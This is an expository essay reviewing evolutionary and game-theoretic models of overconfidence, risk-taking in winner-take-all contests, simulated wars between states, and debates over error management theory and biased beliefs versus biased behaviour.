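When r/c is above 3/2, the stable bias equals ε, the error in contestants' assessments of each other. If they could measure each other perfectly, ε would be zero and overconfidence would be useless. An unbiased contestant would already claim every prize it could win, and an overconfident one would only add fights it was certain to lose.

As errors grow, unbiased contestants give up more prizes they could have won, so overconfidence, which corrects this, becomes more advantageous. With the prize worth 2, an overconfident mutant (k = ε) in an unbiased population has an advantage of only 0.010 if ε is 0.1, compared with 0.188 if ε is 1. Selection for overconfidence should therefore be weak among contestants who know each other well, such as neighbours who have fought many times, and stronger among strangers.

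The model predicts the most overconfidence when prizes are valuable and information about rivals is poor. It is unclear whether people fit this pattern. In Moore and Healy's study, students ranked themselves too low after hard quizzes, when they also had little idea how others had done. But difficulty differs from uncertainty about a rival, and the students were estimating scores rather than deciding whether to fight.

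### What changes if the rules change

The model reduces to the Hawk–Dove game when biases become infinite. A contestant with infinite overconfidence always claims the prize, as a Hawk does, and one with infinite underconfidence never does. When two Hawks meet, each gets r/2 − c on average. In the Hawk–Dove game each gets (V − C)/2, which is the same if V = r and C = 2c. C is twice c because both fighters lose c in this model, whereas only the defeated fighter loses C in Hawk–Dove. Hawks therefore take over if r/c is above 2, which is the same condition as V > C.

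The games still differ when two cautious contestants meet, because Doves share the prize, whereas in Johnson and Fowler's model neither contestant gets it. With a prize of 4 and a loss of 10 from injury, if Doves left the prize unclaimed, the share of Hawks would rise from 40% to 57%, and the average payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.

The assumption that unclaimed prizes are wasted also makes it easier for overconfidence to succeed. If contestants who both held back split the prize equally, they would lose less by holding back, and an overconfident population would be safe from underconfident mutants only if r/c were above 2, instead of 3/2. Which assumption is better depends on the prize. Two firms that both stay out of a new market earn nothing from it, but two fishing villages that don't fight over a bay can both fish there.

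The model also treats every fight as equally harmful and survivable, so it leaves out the catastrophic losses that could favour caution. Its contestants can't bluff, either. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) kept the same payoffs in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, but let contestants exaggerate their strength to others as well as to themselves. Contestants interacted only with their neighbours on a network and copied the overconfidence and bluffing of those who did better.

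In these simulations, changing r/c made no noticeable difference to overconfidence. A population-wide tendency to enter or avoid conflicts had a larger effect. When the population was inclined to avoid conflicts, high levels of overconfidence and bluffing quickly took over, because contestants rarely had to prove their strength. Both declined when the population was inclined to fight, particularly if exposed bluffers had to drop to the lowest levels of confidence and bluffing in the population. Johnson and Fowler's thresholds may therefore not apply to contests in which rivals can mislead each other, or in which contestants imitate only their neighbours.

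The more general result, that a favourable bias can spread, recurs in other settings. In the 2025 study *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, positively biased reasoning became the most common type under strong selection.

### When contestants are equally strong

Overconfidence can also succeed when contestants are equally strong. In *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, Gannon and Zhang (2020) model contestants who each have an even chance of winning a fight but hold different beliefs about that chance.

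The winner of the prize gets R and the other contestant gets L, with each paying an additional c if they fight. If neither fights, both get L. A contestant who believes its chance of winning is q, and who expects its rival to fight, will fight back if

qR + (1 − q)L − c > L,

which means that q is greater than c/(R − L). Gannon and Zhang concentrate on cases where c is between half of R − L and the whole of it. An accurate contestant, with q = 1/2, then prefers to back down if its rival is sure to fight, while a sufficiently overconfident one prefers to fight.

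In the paper's example, R is 6, L is 3 and c is 2. Against a determined rival, fighting is worth 2.5 on average and backing down is worth 3, so an accurate contestant backs down. A contestant that puts its chance of winning at 80% expects 3.4 from fighting, so it fights, as does any contestant that puts the chance above two-thirds.

If contestants can see how confident their rivals are, accurate contestants always give way to very overconfident ones. The overconfident contestant gets 6 and the accurate one gets 3. The overconfident contestant's false belief makes its threat to fight credible. Two overconfident contestants fight each other and average 2.5 each.

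The number of overconfident contestants grows until these costly fights cancel the gains from intimidating others. Where that happens depends on how well cautious contestants deal with each other. If one of each pair takes the prize and the other concedes, they average (R + L)/2, and the overconfident share settles at

(R − L)/(2c).

This is the Hawk–Dove share V/C again, with V = R − L and C = 2c. In the example, the overconfident share is 75% and the average payoff is 3.375, compared with 4.5 if everyone were cautious. If cautious pairs instead choose at random whether to fight, they average only 3 each, and the overconfident share rises to 86%. Gannon and Zhang show that the share always exceeds half when c is in the range they consider.

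Overconfidence therefore succeeds for different reasons in the two models. In Johnson and Fowler's model, it offsets a contestant's own tendency to hesitate, and rivals respond only to the contestant's strength. In Gannon and Zhang's, it succeeds because rivals recognise it and back down.

Gannon and Zhang argue that overconfidence also prevails when contestants can't see each other's beliefs, and that at least two-thirds of the population will then be overconfident. This result is weaker because it assumes that no sizeable group of contestants has exactly accurate beliefs. Such contestants would be indifferent between fighting and conceding, and could choose at random. In the example, if everyone had accurate beliefs and fought six times out of seven, the population would be in equilibrium with nobody overconfident. Everyone would average 3, the same as if they always conceded. Hidden overconfidence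 can therefore survive in this model, but it has no advantage over accurate beliefs combined with a willingness to fight.

Outside the range that Gannon and Zhang consider, confidence matters less. If c is less than half of R − L, even accurate contestants always fight, so overconfidence doesn't change anyone's behavior. If c is greater than R − L, even a contestant who is certain of winning would rather concede than face a determined opponent.

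Gannon and Zhang also describe a case in which accuracy wins, where misjudging one's own ability directly lowers the payoff from fighting by an amount that grows with the square of the error. Both overconfident and underconfident contestants then disappear. This result follows almost immediately from the assumption, but the assumption suits some contests. For example, a climber who overrates herself may choose a route beyond her ability, and the route won't get easier if a rival backs down.

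### Overvaluing the prize

A contestant can also be too eager to fight because it overestimates what it stands to win. It can have this form of optimism bias even if it judges its own strength accurately. The bias would have no effect in Johnson and Fowler's model, because contestants there don't consider the value of the prize. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* (Dugatkin and Dugatkin, 2011) instead simulates animals that decide whether to fight based only on the prize.

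The animals lived on a grid of 2,809 cells and competed with their neighbours for food items worth between 0 and 100 units. Each animal was willing to fight for any item it thought was worth more than 50, so an animal that overestimated food by 25% would fight for anything worth more than 40. If both animals were willing to fight, the winner got 75% of the food, and the loser could lose some of the food it had already eaten. If only one was willing, it got 75% without a fight. If neither was, they split the food equally.

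Dugatkin and Dugatkin tested seven strategies. One valued food accurately, one always overestimated it, and one always underestimated it. The other four overestimated or underestimated it only when hungry or only when relatively full. The simulation allocated places in the next generation according to how much food each strategy had obtained.

In all 360 simulations, ten for each of 36 combinations of settings, a single strategy eventually took over the whole population. Animals that always overestimated the value of food won 269 times, and those that overestimated it only when hungry won the other 91. Neither accurate valuation nor any form of underestimation ever won. More contests per generation favoured constant overestimation, while larger exaggerations favoured overestimating only when hungry.

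Populations rarely start with seven strategies in equal numbers, so Dugatkin and Dugatkin also tested whether overestimation could spread when it was rare. They started with 99% accurate animals and 1% of whichever overestimating strategy had done best under the same settings. The overestimators took over in at least three out of ten runs for every combination of settings, and in all ten for some. If the two strategies had been equally good, the overestimators would have taken over in only about one run in a hundred. In the other runs they died out, which shows that luck still matters to a strategy that starts with few members.

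These results don't depend on wasted prizes, because peaceful animals shared their food. If an item were worth 48 units, two accurate animals would get 24 each. An animal that overestimated food by 25% would get 36 against an accurate rival, which would get nothing. The overestimator would gain 12 units even though the pair's total would fall by 12.

The simulation does not show that real animals overvalue food, and Dugatkin and Dugatkin knew of no study designed to test this. They also accepted that overestimation might succeed in their model only because it made animals fight more often. An animal that valued food accurately, but was willing to fight for anything worth more than 40, would have behaved exactly like one that overestimated food's value by 25%.

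## Overconfident states in simulated wars, and risk-taking where few can win

In Johnson and Fowler's model, contestants meet one rival at a time and benefit from overconfidence because they misjudge that rival's strength. States have several neighbours, grow by conquest and can disappear. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated such states in *Fortune Favours the Bold*. Overconfident states usually took over, even though every state knew exactly how strong its neighbours were.

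### The simulated world

The map is a grid of 30 × 30 provinces. Fifty states share it at the start, averaging 18 provinces each. A state begins with 10 units of resources per province and collects one more unit from each province every round. Its total resources, R, are its military strength.

States differ in their confidence factor, α. A state with resources R believes it has αR, so a state with 100 units and an α of 2 thinks it has 200. A state is unbiased if its α is 1, overconfident if it is higher and underconfident if it is lower. The starting values of α come from a skewed distribution with a median of 1. About two-thirds lie between 0.37 and 2.7, but on average four of the fifty states start out believing they have more than four times their actual resources.

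In each round, all the states go through the same steps simultaneously:

- They collect resources from their provinces.
- They estimate their chance of defeating each neighbour. They attack the neighbour they have the best chance against, provided that this chance exceeds an attack threshold, w, which is normally 0.5.
- They divide their resources among all the wars they are in, including wars that others started, in proportion to the size of each enemy.
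- They fight, and the winner of each war takes one province from the loser.

An attacker's chance of winning depends on its share of the resources that the two sides commit to the war,

r = R_A/(R_A + R_T),

where R_A is what the attacker commits and R_T is what the target commits. The chance rises with r along an S-shaped logistic curve and is exactly one half when r is 0.5. A parameter k, normally 5, determines how steep the curve is, and so how reliably the stronger side wins. States know this function. They can't foresee whether a third state will attack them or their target in the same round.

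The confidence factor affects only the decision to attack. Actual resources decide the war, and neighbours always see a state's true strength, so an overconfident state can't frighten them into giving way. Johnson and colleagues chose this rule because overconfidence would have an automatic advantage if rivals believed it.

When a state loses its capital, its provinces become independent states, as do provinces that an enemy cuts off from their capital. These new states inherit the old state's α, so a defeated empire can leave behind several states that are just as overconfident. States never change their α and no new values appear, so selection works entirely through conquest. A simulation ends when one state has conquered the map or when 50 rounds pass without fighting.

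With w at 0.5, a state attacks its weakest neighbour if αR_A is greater than R_T. Its choice of target therefore doesn't depend on α. Overconfident and unbiased states behave differently only when all their neighbours are at least as strong as they are. An unbiased state then doesn't attack, while an overconfident one may attack the weakest neighbour.

These extra wars look like a bad idea. An attacker gains a province if it wins and loses one if it doesn't, so with a chance p of winning it gains 2p − 1 provinces on average. If its chance is 40%, it loses an average of a fifth of a province per war. Johnson and colleagues' null hypothesis was therefore that overconfident states would be wiped out.

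### Why overconfident states survived

Johnson and colleagues call one reason for overconfident states' success the "lottery effect". These states fight more wars, and although many are destroyed, a few win several in a row. Suppose a state needs four consecutive victories to become the strongest in its region and has a 40% chance of winning each war. Its chance of success is only 2.6%, but among forty such states, one will succeed on average. A state that never attacks has no chance of growing, and its stronger neighbours may still wear it down.

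Early victories also make later ones easier. Each captured province gives the state resources every round, which improve its chances in its next war, and no longer supplies a rival. A lucky overconfident state can therefore become strong enough to win most of its wars, and its bias then does it much less harm.

Overconfident states also benefit from joint attacks that nobody planned. Suppose a state with 100 units has two neighbours with 60 units each. If one neighbour attacks alone, it has only 37.5% of the resources in the war and will probably lose. If both attack in the same round, the victim has to send 50 units against each. Each attacker then has 60 of the 110 units in its own war, or about 55%, which gives it the better odds.

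An unbiased neighbour would never attack, because it has 60 units and the victim has 100. But if two neighbours have an α of 2, each wrongly believes it has 120 units, so both attack. This is the right decision because they have 120 units between them, although neither knows that the other is coming. If only one had been overconfident, it would have attacked alone and probably lost.

The attack threshold can also favour overconfidence. If states attack only when they believe they are at least twice as strong as their target (a w above 0.5), unbiased states pass up many wars that they would probably win. A state with an α of 2 attacks whenever it really is the stronger side, so its bias cancels out the rule's excessive caution. If w is below 0.5, states will attack stronger neighbours, and underconfidence corrects the rule instead.

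If states demand overwhelming superiority before they attack, overconfident states do even better. Johnson and colleagues think real states are more like this than the reverse. However, the attack threshold, w, can't explain their main results, because they set it at 0.5, where an unbiased state already attacks whenever it is stronger than its weakest neighbour. Those results must come from the extra wars and the joint attacks.

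### How much overconfidence the simulations produced

Johnson and colleagues varied five settings: the size of the grid, whether it had edges, the number of states, the decisiveness of war (k) and the spread of the starting values of α. They ran the simulation 50 times for each of the 162 possible combinations. In these simulations, states could lose only provinces by fighting.

The median α at the end was above 1 for every combination. The medians averaged 1.611 and ranged from 1.047 to 3.091. A state with the average α would attack neighbours up to about 60% stronger than itself. A state with the lowest would overrate itself by less than 5%, which is nearly accurate. Most simulations ended with a single state, so 50 runs often yield little more than 50 values of α, and a median of 1.047 could easily be due to chance. But all 162 medians were above 1, and about half should have been below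 it if confidence had made no difference.

Moderate overconfidence did better than extreme overconfidence. This fits the decision rule, under which a state with an enormous α attacks its weakest neighbour even if it has almost no chance of winning. Results still varied a lot between runs. In one run that Johnson and colleagues show, states with the surviving strategy overestimated their resources about fourfold.

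They then made each side in a war lose resources equal to a fraction q of what its opponent had committed. If q is 0.1 and a state with 60 units attacks one with 100, the attacker loses 10 units, or a sixth of its strength, while the target loses only 6. The weaker side therefore loses more, and in the extra wars that overconfident states start, the weaker side is the attacker.

As q rose, the median α fell. Overconfident states still prevailed when the losses from fighting were fairly small, but not when they were large. In Johnson and Fowler's model, too, overconfidence prevails only when the prize is large enough relative to the losses from fighting. Johnson and colleagues expect overconfidence to survive larger losses if states also demand a large advantage before attacking, or if they are fighting over land that neither side owns yet. They also point out that the leaders who decide on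 war often don't suffer these losses themselves.

### What the war model leaves out

The most important omission is probably defensive alliances. Several simulated states can attack the same weak neighbour without coordinating, each for its own reasons, but none can come to its aid. Johnson and colleagues accept that defensive alliances could reduce the advantage of overconfidence. They defend the omission by arguing that such alliances don't arise spontaneously, since every state would rather leave the fighting to others, and a weak state is often safer siding with the aggressor.

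This is a fair description of the difficulty, but states sometimes overcome it, as the Allies did against Germany in the Second World War. Modellers can also include alliances. *Countries as agents in a global-scale computational model* (Walbert, Caton and colleagues, 2018) simulates countries that have formal defence agreements, demand tribute from each other and may start a war if the target refuses. The results of *Fortune Favours the Bold* apply most directly to a world where a victim has to fight alone.

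The states also don't learn. Johnson and colleagues argue that learning would only speed up the spread of overconfidence, because states would see that it works and copy it. That is plausible if states imitate successful conquerors, but they could also learn from their own defeats, which this argument doesn't cover. A state that has lost three wars it expected to win has good reason to lower its α. Johnson and colleagues do cite historical research suggesting that states often fail to change their behaviour after such failures.

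They also say that periods of peace would slow the process without changing the outcome. This depends on the model's assumption that states can grow only by conquest. Every province yields one unit per round, however its rulers treat it. If states could make their provinces more productive in peacetime, a cautious state might become richer while its neighbours fought, and longer periods of peace would help it.

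Wars in the simulation are also very simple, since each round of fighting transfers one province. *Uncertainty, Overconfidence, and War* instead models a continuing fight in which each side tries to infer whether the other is about to surrender. In this model, overconfidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, though overconfident leaders are more likely to start one and stay in it longer. More overconfidence prolongs a war when leaders overestimate themselves only slightly, but can shorten it when they overestimate themselves greatly.

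The evidence from real wars is mixed. Johnson and colleagues mention the European scramble for Africa and the conquest of India as cases where early aggression led to lasting gains. But they also cite studies finding that states that started wars lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and a majority since 1945. They suggest that overconfidence may have spread when conquest was more profitable and persisted after conditions changed, but they don't claim that it still benefits states.

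### Contests with only one winner

Most of the simulations ended with one state controlling the whole map. By then, it didn't matter how well the average overconfident state had done. Similarly, in van Veelen and Nowak's example, the richest person is a gambler even though the average roulette player loses money. The same reasoning applies to any contest in which only the best result counts, even if nobody fights and everybody judges the odds correctly.

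Suppose ten contestants compete for one prize, which goes to the highest score. Nine of them play safe and always score 1. The tenth gambles, scoring 2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. The gambler has the lowest average score but wins 30% of the time. The nine careful contestants share the remaining 70%, so each wins 7.8% of the time.

If winners leave more copies of themselves, gambling spreads. The table shows what happens as more of the ten contestants gamble, with ties broken at random.

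| Gamblers among the ten | Chance that each gambler wins | Chance that each careful contestant wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.4% |
| 9 | 10.7% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

Gamblers always do better than careful contestants, so eventually everyone gambles. Each contestant then has a 10% chance of winning, the same as when everyone was careful, but the average score has fallen from 1 to 0.6.

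Whether this is a loss depends on what the scores represent. If they are the profits of ten banks, gambling leaves the banks poorer as a group. If they measure the quality of ten research teams' inventions, and everyone can use the best one, gambling may be an improvement, because the best score among ten gamblers averages 1.94, compared with 1 among ten careful contestants.

The size of the group matters as much as the gamble. In a group of two, the gambler wins 30% of the time, less than its fair share of 50%, so gambling dies out. It also dies out in groups of three. In groups of four to six, a lone gambler wins more than its fair share, but so does a lone careful contestant among gamblers, so both types survive. Gambling takes over completely only in groups of seven or more. Caution does better in small groups because a safe score of 1 is often enough to beat one or two unlucky gamblers.

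Contestants who are behind have an even stronger reason to gamble. If one of the ten could score only 0.9 by playing safe, it would never win that way, so it would do better to take any gamble with some chance of a score above 1. An overconfident state surrounded by stronger neighbours is in a similar position, but it attacks because it misjudges its strength, not because it has worked out that it has little to lose.

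### When winner-take-all contests favour risk

*On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) shows mathematically that winner-take-all contests, such as patent races, eliminate the cautious only under certain conditions. Economists had long supposed that the cautious would die out in such contests.

In their main model, a very large population splits at random into groups of m contestants every generation. Each contestant inherits a preference for a gamble, or lottery, and draws a score from it. The contestant with the highest score in each group leaves m offspring with the same preference, and the others leave none. A lottery takes over the population if the contestants who choose it win more than their proportional share of the time in every possible mixed group.

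Dekel and Scotchmer show that this doesn't always favour risk when contestants meet in pairs. Consider three lotteries that all give an average score of 1:

- The safe lottery always gives 1.
- The moderate lottery gives 1.5 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise.
- The long shot gives 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.25 otherwise.

The moderate lottery beats the safe one two times out of three. The safe lottery beats the long shot just as often, because the long shot usually gives a low score and gains nothing extra from winning by a wide margin. The long shot beats the moderate lottery five times out of nine, so each lottery usually beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. A population would be in balance if three-sevenths chose the moderate lottery, three-sevenths the long shot and one-seventh the safe one, but Dekel and Scotchmer did not check whether it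 would return to that balance after a disturbance.

In large groups, contestants who bet on the long shot take over, because somebody will almost certainly score 2.5 and anyone who can't reach that score has hardly any chance of winning. Dekel and Scotchmer call the general condition "tail dominance". One lottery tail-dominates another if, for every score above some high threshold, it is at least as likely to beat that score, and for some of those scores more likely. Only the best possible results count, so a lottery can have this property even if it usually produces terrible scores. The rarer the exceptional result, the larger the group must be before betting on it beats playing safe.

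Dekel and Scotchmer found that the case for risk-taking is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest, with the winner producing the entire next generation, than when contestants compete in many separate groups. They compare a lottery that gives 1 or 2 with equal probability to one that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The first is clearly better, and it takes over when there are many separate groups, because in some groups nobody scores 2 and a score of 1 can win. But in one huge contest somebody always scores 2, so it never matters whether the others score 1 or 0. If occasional mutations keep both lotteries in use, each is played by nearly the whole population about half the time.

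A lottery prevails in a single huge contest if, and only if, it can produce a score that the alternative can never reach. The gamble in the example of ten contestants meets this condition, because no careful contestant can score 2. Similarly, a reckless climber has an advantage over a careful one only if every route to the summit is dangerous.

Dekel and Scotchmer wanted to explain why men seem to take more risks than women, and suggested that human males may have inherited this tendency from ancestors who competed for mates. They call their evidence indirect. Male elephant seals come close to the model's assumptions, since fewer than one in ten males in a study Dekel and Scotchmer cite ever bred. But even in such species, no single male fathers the entire next generation, so the version of the model with many small groups is more realistic. Risk-taking has the least certain advantage in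 that version.

People can also set up winner-take-all contests on purpose. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) study contestants who choose both how hard to work and how much luck affects their output. For a wide range of assumptions about the cost of effort, giving the whole prize to the top performer maximises expected effort or output. An employer or research funder might therefore prefer such a contest even if it leads contestants to take more risks.

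### A wargame with human players

In 2006, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues published an experiment on whether overconfident people start more wars. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a set of wargames on networked computers, in which volunteers played political leaders trying to resolve a dispute. The players predicted how well they would do, and the experimenters compared these predictions with the players' decisions and results.

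*Overconfidence is a disadvantage in war, finds study* (2006), a New Scientist article about the experiment, reports that players with higher expectations were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks. Players who launched such attacks had predicted, on average, that they would come 60th out of 200, while those who avoided war had predicted 75th. The average rank is about 100, so both groups expected to do better than average. Men were overconfident about their chances of success, while women were not.

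Overconfidence did not help the players who had it. The researchers reported that "those who expected to do best tended to do worst." This is compatible with the simulated wars, because the wargame compared how confident and less confident players did in general, while the simulation showed which states were left after many rounds of conquest. A strategy can have poor results on average and still produce the eventual winner, as gambling does in the group of ten. To test the lottery effect in a wargame, researchers would need to check whether the very best players were unusually confident, and let victories in one round strengthen players in the next.

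The wargame also can't show that overconfidence caused the attacks or the poor results, because the experimenters measured the players' confidence without changing it. For example, people who expect to win a game may simply be more competitive. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues raised a related concern that players might have attacked to win a game rather than because they thought it was the best policy.

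They therefore asked 130 men, mostly students at the University of California at Santa Barbara, to imagine being the US president during three crises: an airliner hijacking, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. The men could make concessions, negotiate or use force in each crisis, and they were told that there was no right answer. Each man also rated how likely his chosen policy was to succeed, from 0 to 10.

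Men who chose more aggressive policies were more confident of success. But *Dead Certain* acknowledges that this measures confidence rather than overconfidence, since nobody can know whether an imaginary raid would have worked. The men were also rating policies they had already chosen, so some may have chosen force because they believed it generally works, whatever they thought of their own abilities.

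## Does selection favour false beliefs or only bold decisions?

In Johnson and Fowler's model and in the simulated wars, overconfident contestants succeed because they claim prizes and start wars when accurate contestants do not. Their beliefs affect their payoffs only through their actions, so a contestant with accurate beliefs could act the same way if it were willing to fight at worse odds. Several critics have therefore argued that such models explain why contestants make bold decisions, but not why they have false beliefs about their own strength.

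### Different beliefs, same conduct

An overconfident contestant in Johnson and Fowler's model claims the prize if its own strength plus a bias, k, exceeds its estimate of its rival's strength. This is the same as claiming the prize if

(estimate of the rival's strength) − (own true strength) < k.

A contestant of strength 10 with a bias of 1 thinks its strength is 11, so it challenges any rival that seems weaker than 11. A second contestant knows its strength is 10 but is willing to challenge rivals that seem up to 1 stronger, so it challenges the same rivals. A third also knows its strength is 10 but takes every rival to be 1 weaker than the evidence suggests, and it challenges the same rivals too. All three claim the same prizes and get into the same fights, so their payoffs are identical and selection can't favour one over the others.

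Van Veelen and Nowak left future studies to decide whether inflated self-belief or a bolder decision rule describes people better. The simulated wars are ambiguous in the same way. A state that judged its own strength accurately but was willing to attack neighbours up to twice as strong would fight the same wars as one that believed it had twice its actual resources.

### Error management theory

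Error management theory offers a general reason why selection might favour mistakes in one direction. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed it in 2000, and Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, set it out mathematically. A decision can be wrong in two ways, and one is usually more harmful than the other. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast is a nuisance, but people can die if it stays silent during a fire. Manufacturers therefore make alarms oversensitive, even though this increases the total number of mistakes.

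Suppose that acting is the right decision with probability p. Acting when one shouldn't costs F, for a false alarm, and failing to act when one should costs M, for a miss. Both costs are relative to the payoff from the right decision. Acting then costs (1 − p)F on average, and holding back costs pM. Acting is better if

p > F/(F + M).

If the two mistakes cost the same, one should act when p is above 50%. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 25%. McKay and Efferson (2010) stress in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that small differences in cost account for most of the change in the threshold. Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold by 25 percentage points, more than any further increase can.

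Haselton and Nettle's main example is a possible snake in the grass. They assume there are nine sticks for every snake, and that a walker loses 1 unit by moving away from a stick and up to 50 by ignoring a snake. If the loss from a snake is 50, she should move away whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose she sees a shape that is four times as common among sticks as among snakes. Since sticks are also nine times as numerous, the odds are 36 to 1 that it is a stick. The chance of a snake is therefore 1/37, or 2.7%, so she should still move away. In 37 such encounters, she would lose 36 units on average by always moving away and 50 by ignoring every shape.

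The formula also applies to fights. Against a rival that is sure to resist, a contestant that fights and is beaten loses c, and one that gives way when it would have won forgoes r − c. A contestant should therefore fight if its chance of winning is above c/r. If the prize is worth four times the cost of a fight, it should fight even with a 30% chance of winning. Johnson and Fowler's contestants can't follow this rule because they consider only whether they are stronger.

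In Haselton and Nettle's theory, the same person can be too fearful about one thing and too hopeful about another. Selection favours alarm where missing a danger does serious harm, and optimism where failure does little harm and success is valuable.

### Biased conduct and biased beliefs

The walker moves away from a stick 36 times out of 37, but she needn't believe that any of the sticks is probably a snake. Haselton and Nettle would still say she had adopted the belief that the stick was a snake, because they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". McKay and Efferson object that this definition confuses beliefs with behaviour.

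McKay and Efferson call conduct biased if one kind of mistake outnumbers the other. They call beliefs biased only if they differ systematically from the beliefs that Bayes' rule would produce from the same evidence. Conduct can become biased simply because one mistake does more harm than the other. In their example, a man is willing to approach any woman if he has at least a 1% chance of success. If he knows that 2% of women would welcome his advances, he will approach every woman he meets and be rejected 98% of the time, even though he holds no false beliefs. Coughing is also biased, though it doesn't require beliefs. People often cough when nothing threatens their lungs, because a needless cough does much less harm than an infection.

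The definition of an unbiased decision causes a related problem. Haselton and Nettle call a decision unbiased if the person adopts whichever belief makes the evidence more likely. As McKay and Efferson point out, this assumes that both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, which Haselton and Nettle acknowledge but do not emphasise. If there are nine sticks for every snake, a shape that is twice as common among snakes as among sticks is still a stick 82% of the time. A walker who took this into account and only wanted to be right as often as possible would, by this definition, be biased against seeing snakes.

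Modellers still use "bias" to describe behaviour. For example, *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, a 2024 model of prey, defines bias as how far an animal's threshold for fleeing lies from the midpoint between the signals it would expect with and without a predator.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to belief because different mistaken beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. A state that attacks too often may overrate its chances of winning, overvalue the land or underestimate the harm from war. It could even underrate its chances if it overvalued the land enough to compensate. McKay and Efferson show mathematically that infinitely many combinations of such beliefs can produce the same increase in boldness.

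*On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes cognitive biases, which are errors in what an individual believes, from outcome biases, which are departures from the best behaviour. Outcome biases are harmful by definition, but a cognitive bias can be optimal if it leads to the right decision. In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence is useful when prizes are valuable because it corrects a decision rule that would otherwise be too timid.

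Johnson and Fowler's model restricts contestants to a timid rule. If they could instead weigh the prize against the harm from fighting, they could be bold without deceiving themselves. McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, therefore call the model's overconfidence "an artefact of the constraint".

McKay and Efferson think that error management theory needs a constraint too. Their example is the finding that people hear approaching sounds as closer than they are, which Haselton and Nettle explain by saying that it is better to be ready too early than too late. But it would be better still to know exactly when the object will arrive and to start moving in good time. A false estimate is advantageous only if something prevents people from making an accurate one, in which case it is better to err on the early side.

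### Could a false belief be cheaper than a calculation?

In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) accept that the contestants in Johnson and Fowler's model behave like fully informed, rational actors who add a "risk premium" to every decision. They reply that real animals rarely know the probabilities and costs of their mistakes, and that even if they did, combining them would be demanding and prone to error. A bias can lead to equally good decisions with much less information.

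Researchers have proposed four reasons why natural selection might produce a bias instead of a careful calculation. A bias might use fewer biological resources. It might allow faster responses to dangers such as snakes. It might need only a small change to abilities that an animal already has. And it might be the best solution that selection can reach in small steps, if every route to a better one passes through changes that make the animal worse off.

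This is a good argument against expecting animals to calculate, but it doesn't show that their beliefs will be false. A rule such as "challenge rivals that seem up to 1 stronger" is as quick and simple as "add 1 to your own strength and challenge weaker rivals". Both require the animal to compare two strengths and adjust by a fixed amount. Inflating self-belief may even be worse, because an animal can use the same estimate of its strength in many decisions. An inflated estimate would distort all of them, while a bold rule about rivals would affect only contests.

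Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues also cite neuroscience research suggesting that biases often affect people's thinking as well as their behaviour, and Kahneman and Tversky's conclusion that people do not reason by Bayes' rule at all. That conclusion supports the claim that people have limited minds. But limited minds could err in any direction, so it doesn't explain why people should overrate themselves.

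McNamara and colleagues reject Johnson and Fowler's explanation, but they think that a genuine bias can evolve when contestants learn from each other's behaviour. They simulated groups whose members play the Hawk–Dove game many times and learn which strategy earns them more. In one example, the prize is worth 2, an injury subtracts 4 and each group has ten members. Five end up playing mostly Hawk and five mostly Dove. Each Hawk plays four other Hawks and five Doves, so it averages 0.67, while each Dove averages 0.44. A Dove that switched would average only 0.33, because there would then be six Hawks, so it learns to remain a Dove.

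A mutant that overvalues the prize keeps playing Hawk even when Dove would give it a higher immediate payoff. This lowers the others' payoff from playing Hawk, so some of them learn to play Dove, which leaves the mutant better off. In the simulations, contestants evolved to overvalue the prize substantially in small groups, but hardly at all in groups of 50, where one member has little influence on what the others learn. The average payoff fell as the bias spread.

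McNamara and colleagues call this bias genuine because their contestants take both the prize and the injury into account. But they accept that evolution depends on how individuals behave, and that different biases could produce the same behaviour. A contestant could also value the prize correctly but keep playing Hawk because it foresaw that the others would give way. The bias produces the same behaviour in an animal that can't foresee this.

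Learning doesn't always favour an inflated self-image either. Leimar and McNamara (2019), in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, studied groups whose members invest in something that benefits everyone. In these groups, selection favours individuals who act as if they were less capable than they are, because this keeps others from leaving the work to them.

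### Optimism that leads to inaction

Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, doubts that error management theory can explain why people are too optimistic about their own lives. A person who thinks she sees a snake reliably jumps back, so researchers can compare the consequences of jumping and of staying put. But psychologists usually measure optimism bias by asking people how likely something is to happen to them. Someone who thinks she is unlikely to be mugged might carry mace, avoid certain streets or take no precautions. Nobody can tell whether her optimism harms her unless they know what she does. She may even be optimistic because she plans to take precautions, in which case the optimism didn't cause her behaviour.

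Jefferson also argues that people don't need optimism to have good reason to take worthwhile risks. Suppose someone thinks she has a 40% chance of success when the true figure is 20%. If success is valuable enough to make the attempt worthwhile at 20%, she would have good reason to try even if she knew the true odds. However, Jefferson suggests that false hope might make it easier for people to take such risks. If people who knew the odds would lack the nerve to act on them, that would be a constraint of the kind McKay and Efferson ask for.

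Jefferson's other objections are empirical. Optimism can encourage people to keep investing in a project that is likely to fail, so they lose more than if it had failed early. An entrepreneur can lose years of work and all her savings. Optimism can also make people complacent. Haselton and Nettle interpret people's optimism about their health as confidence that healthy habits will work, but Jefferson cites a study of an influenza outbreak at a college in which unrealistically optimistic people were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. Another study linked optimism about AIDS to healthier behaviour among HIV-positive men, though Jefferson questions how it measured optimism.

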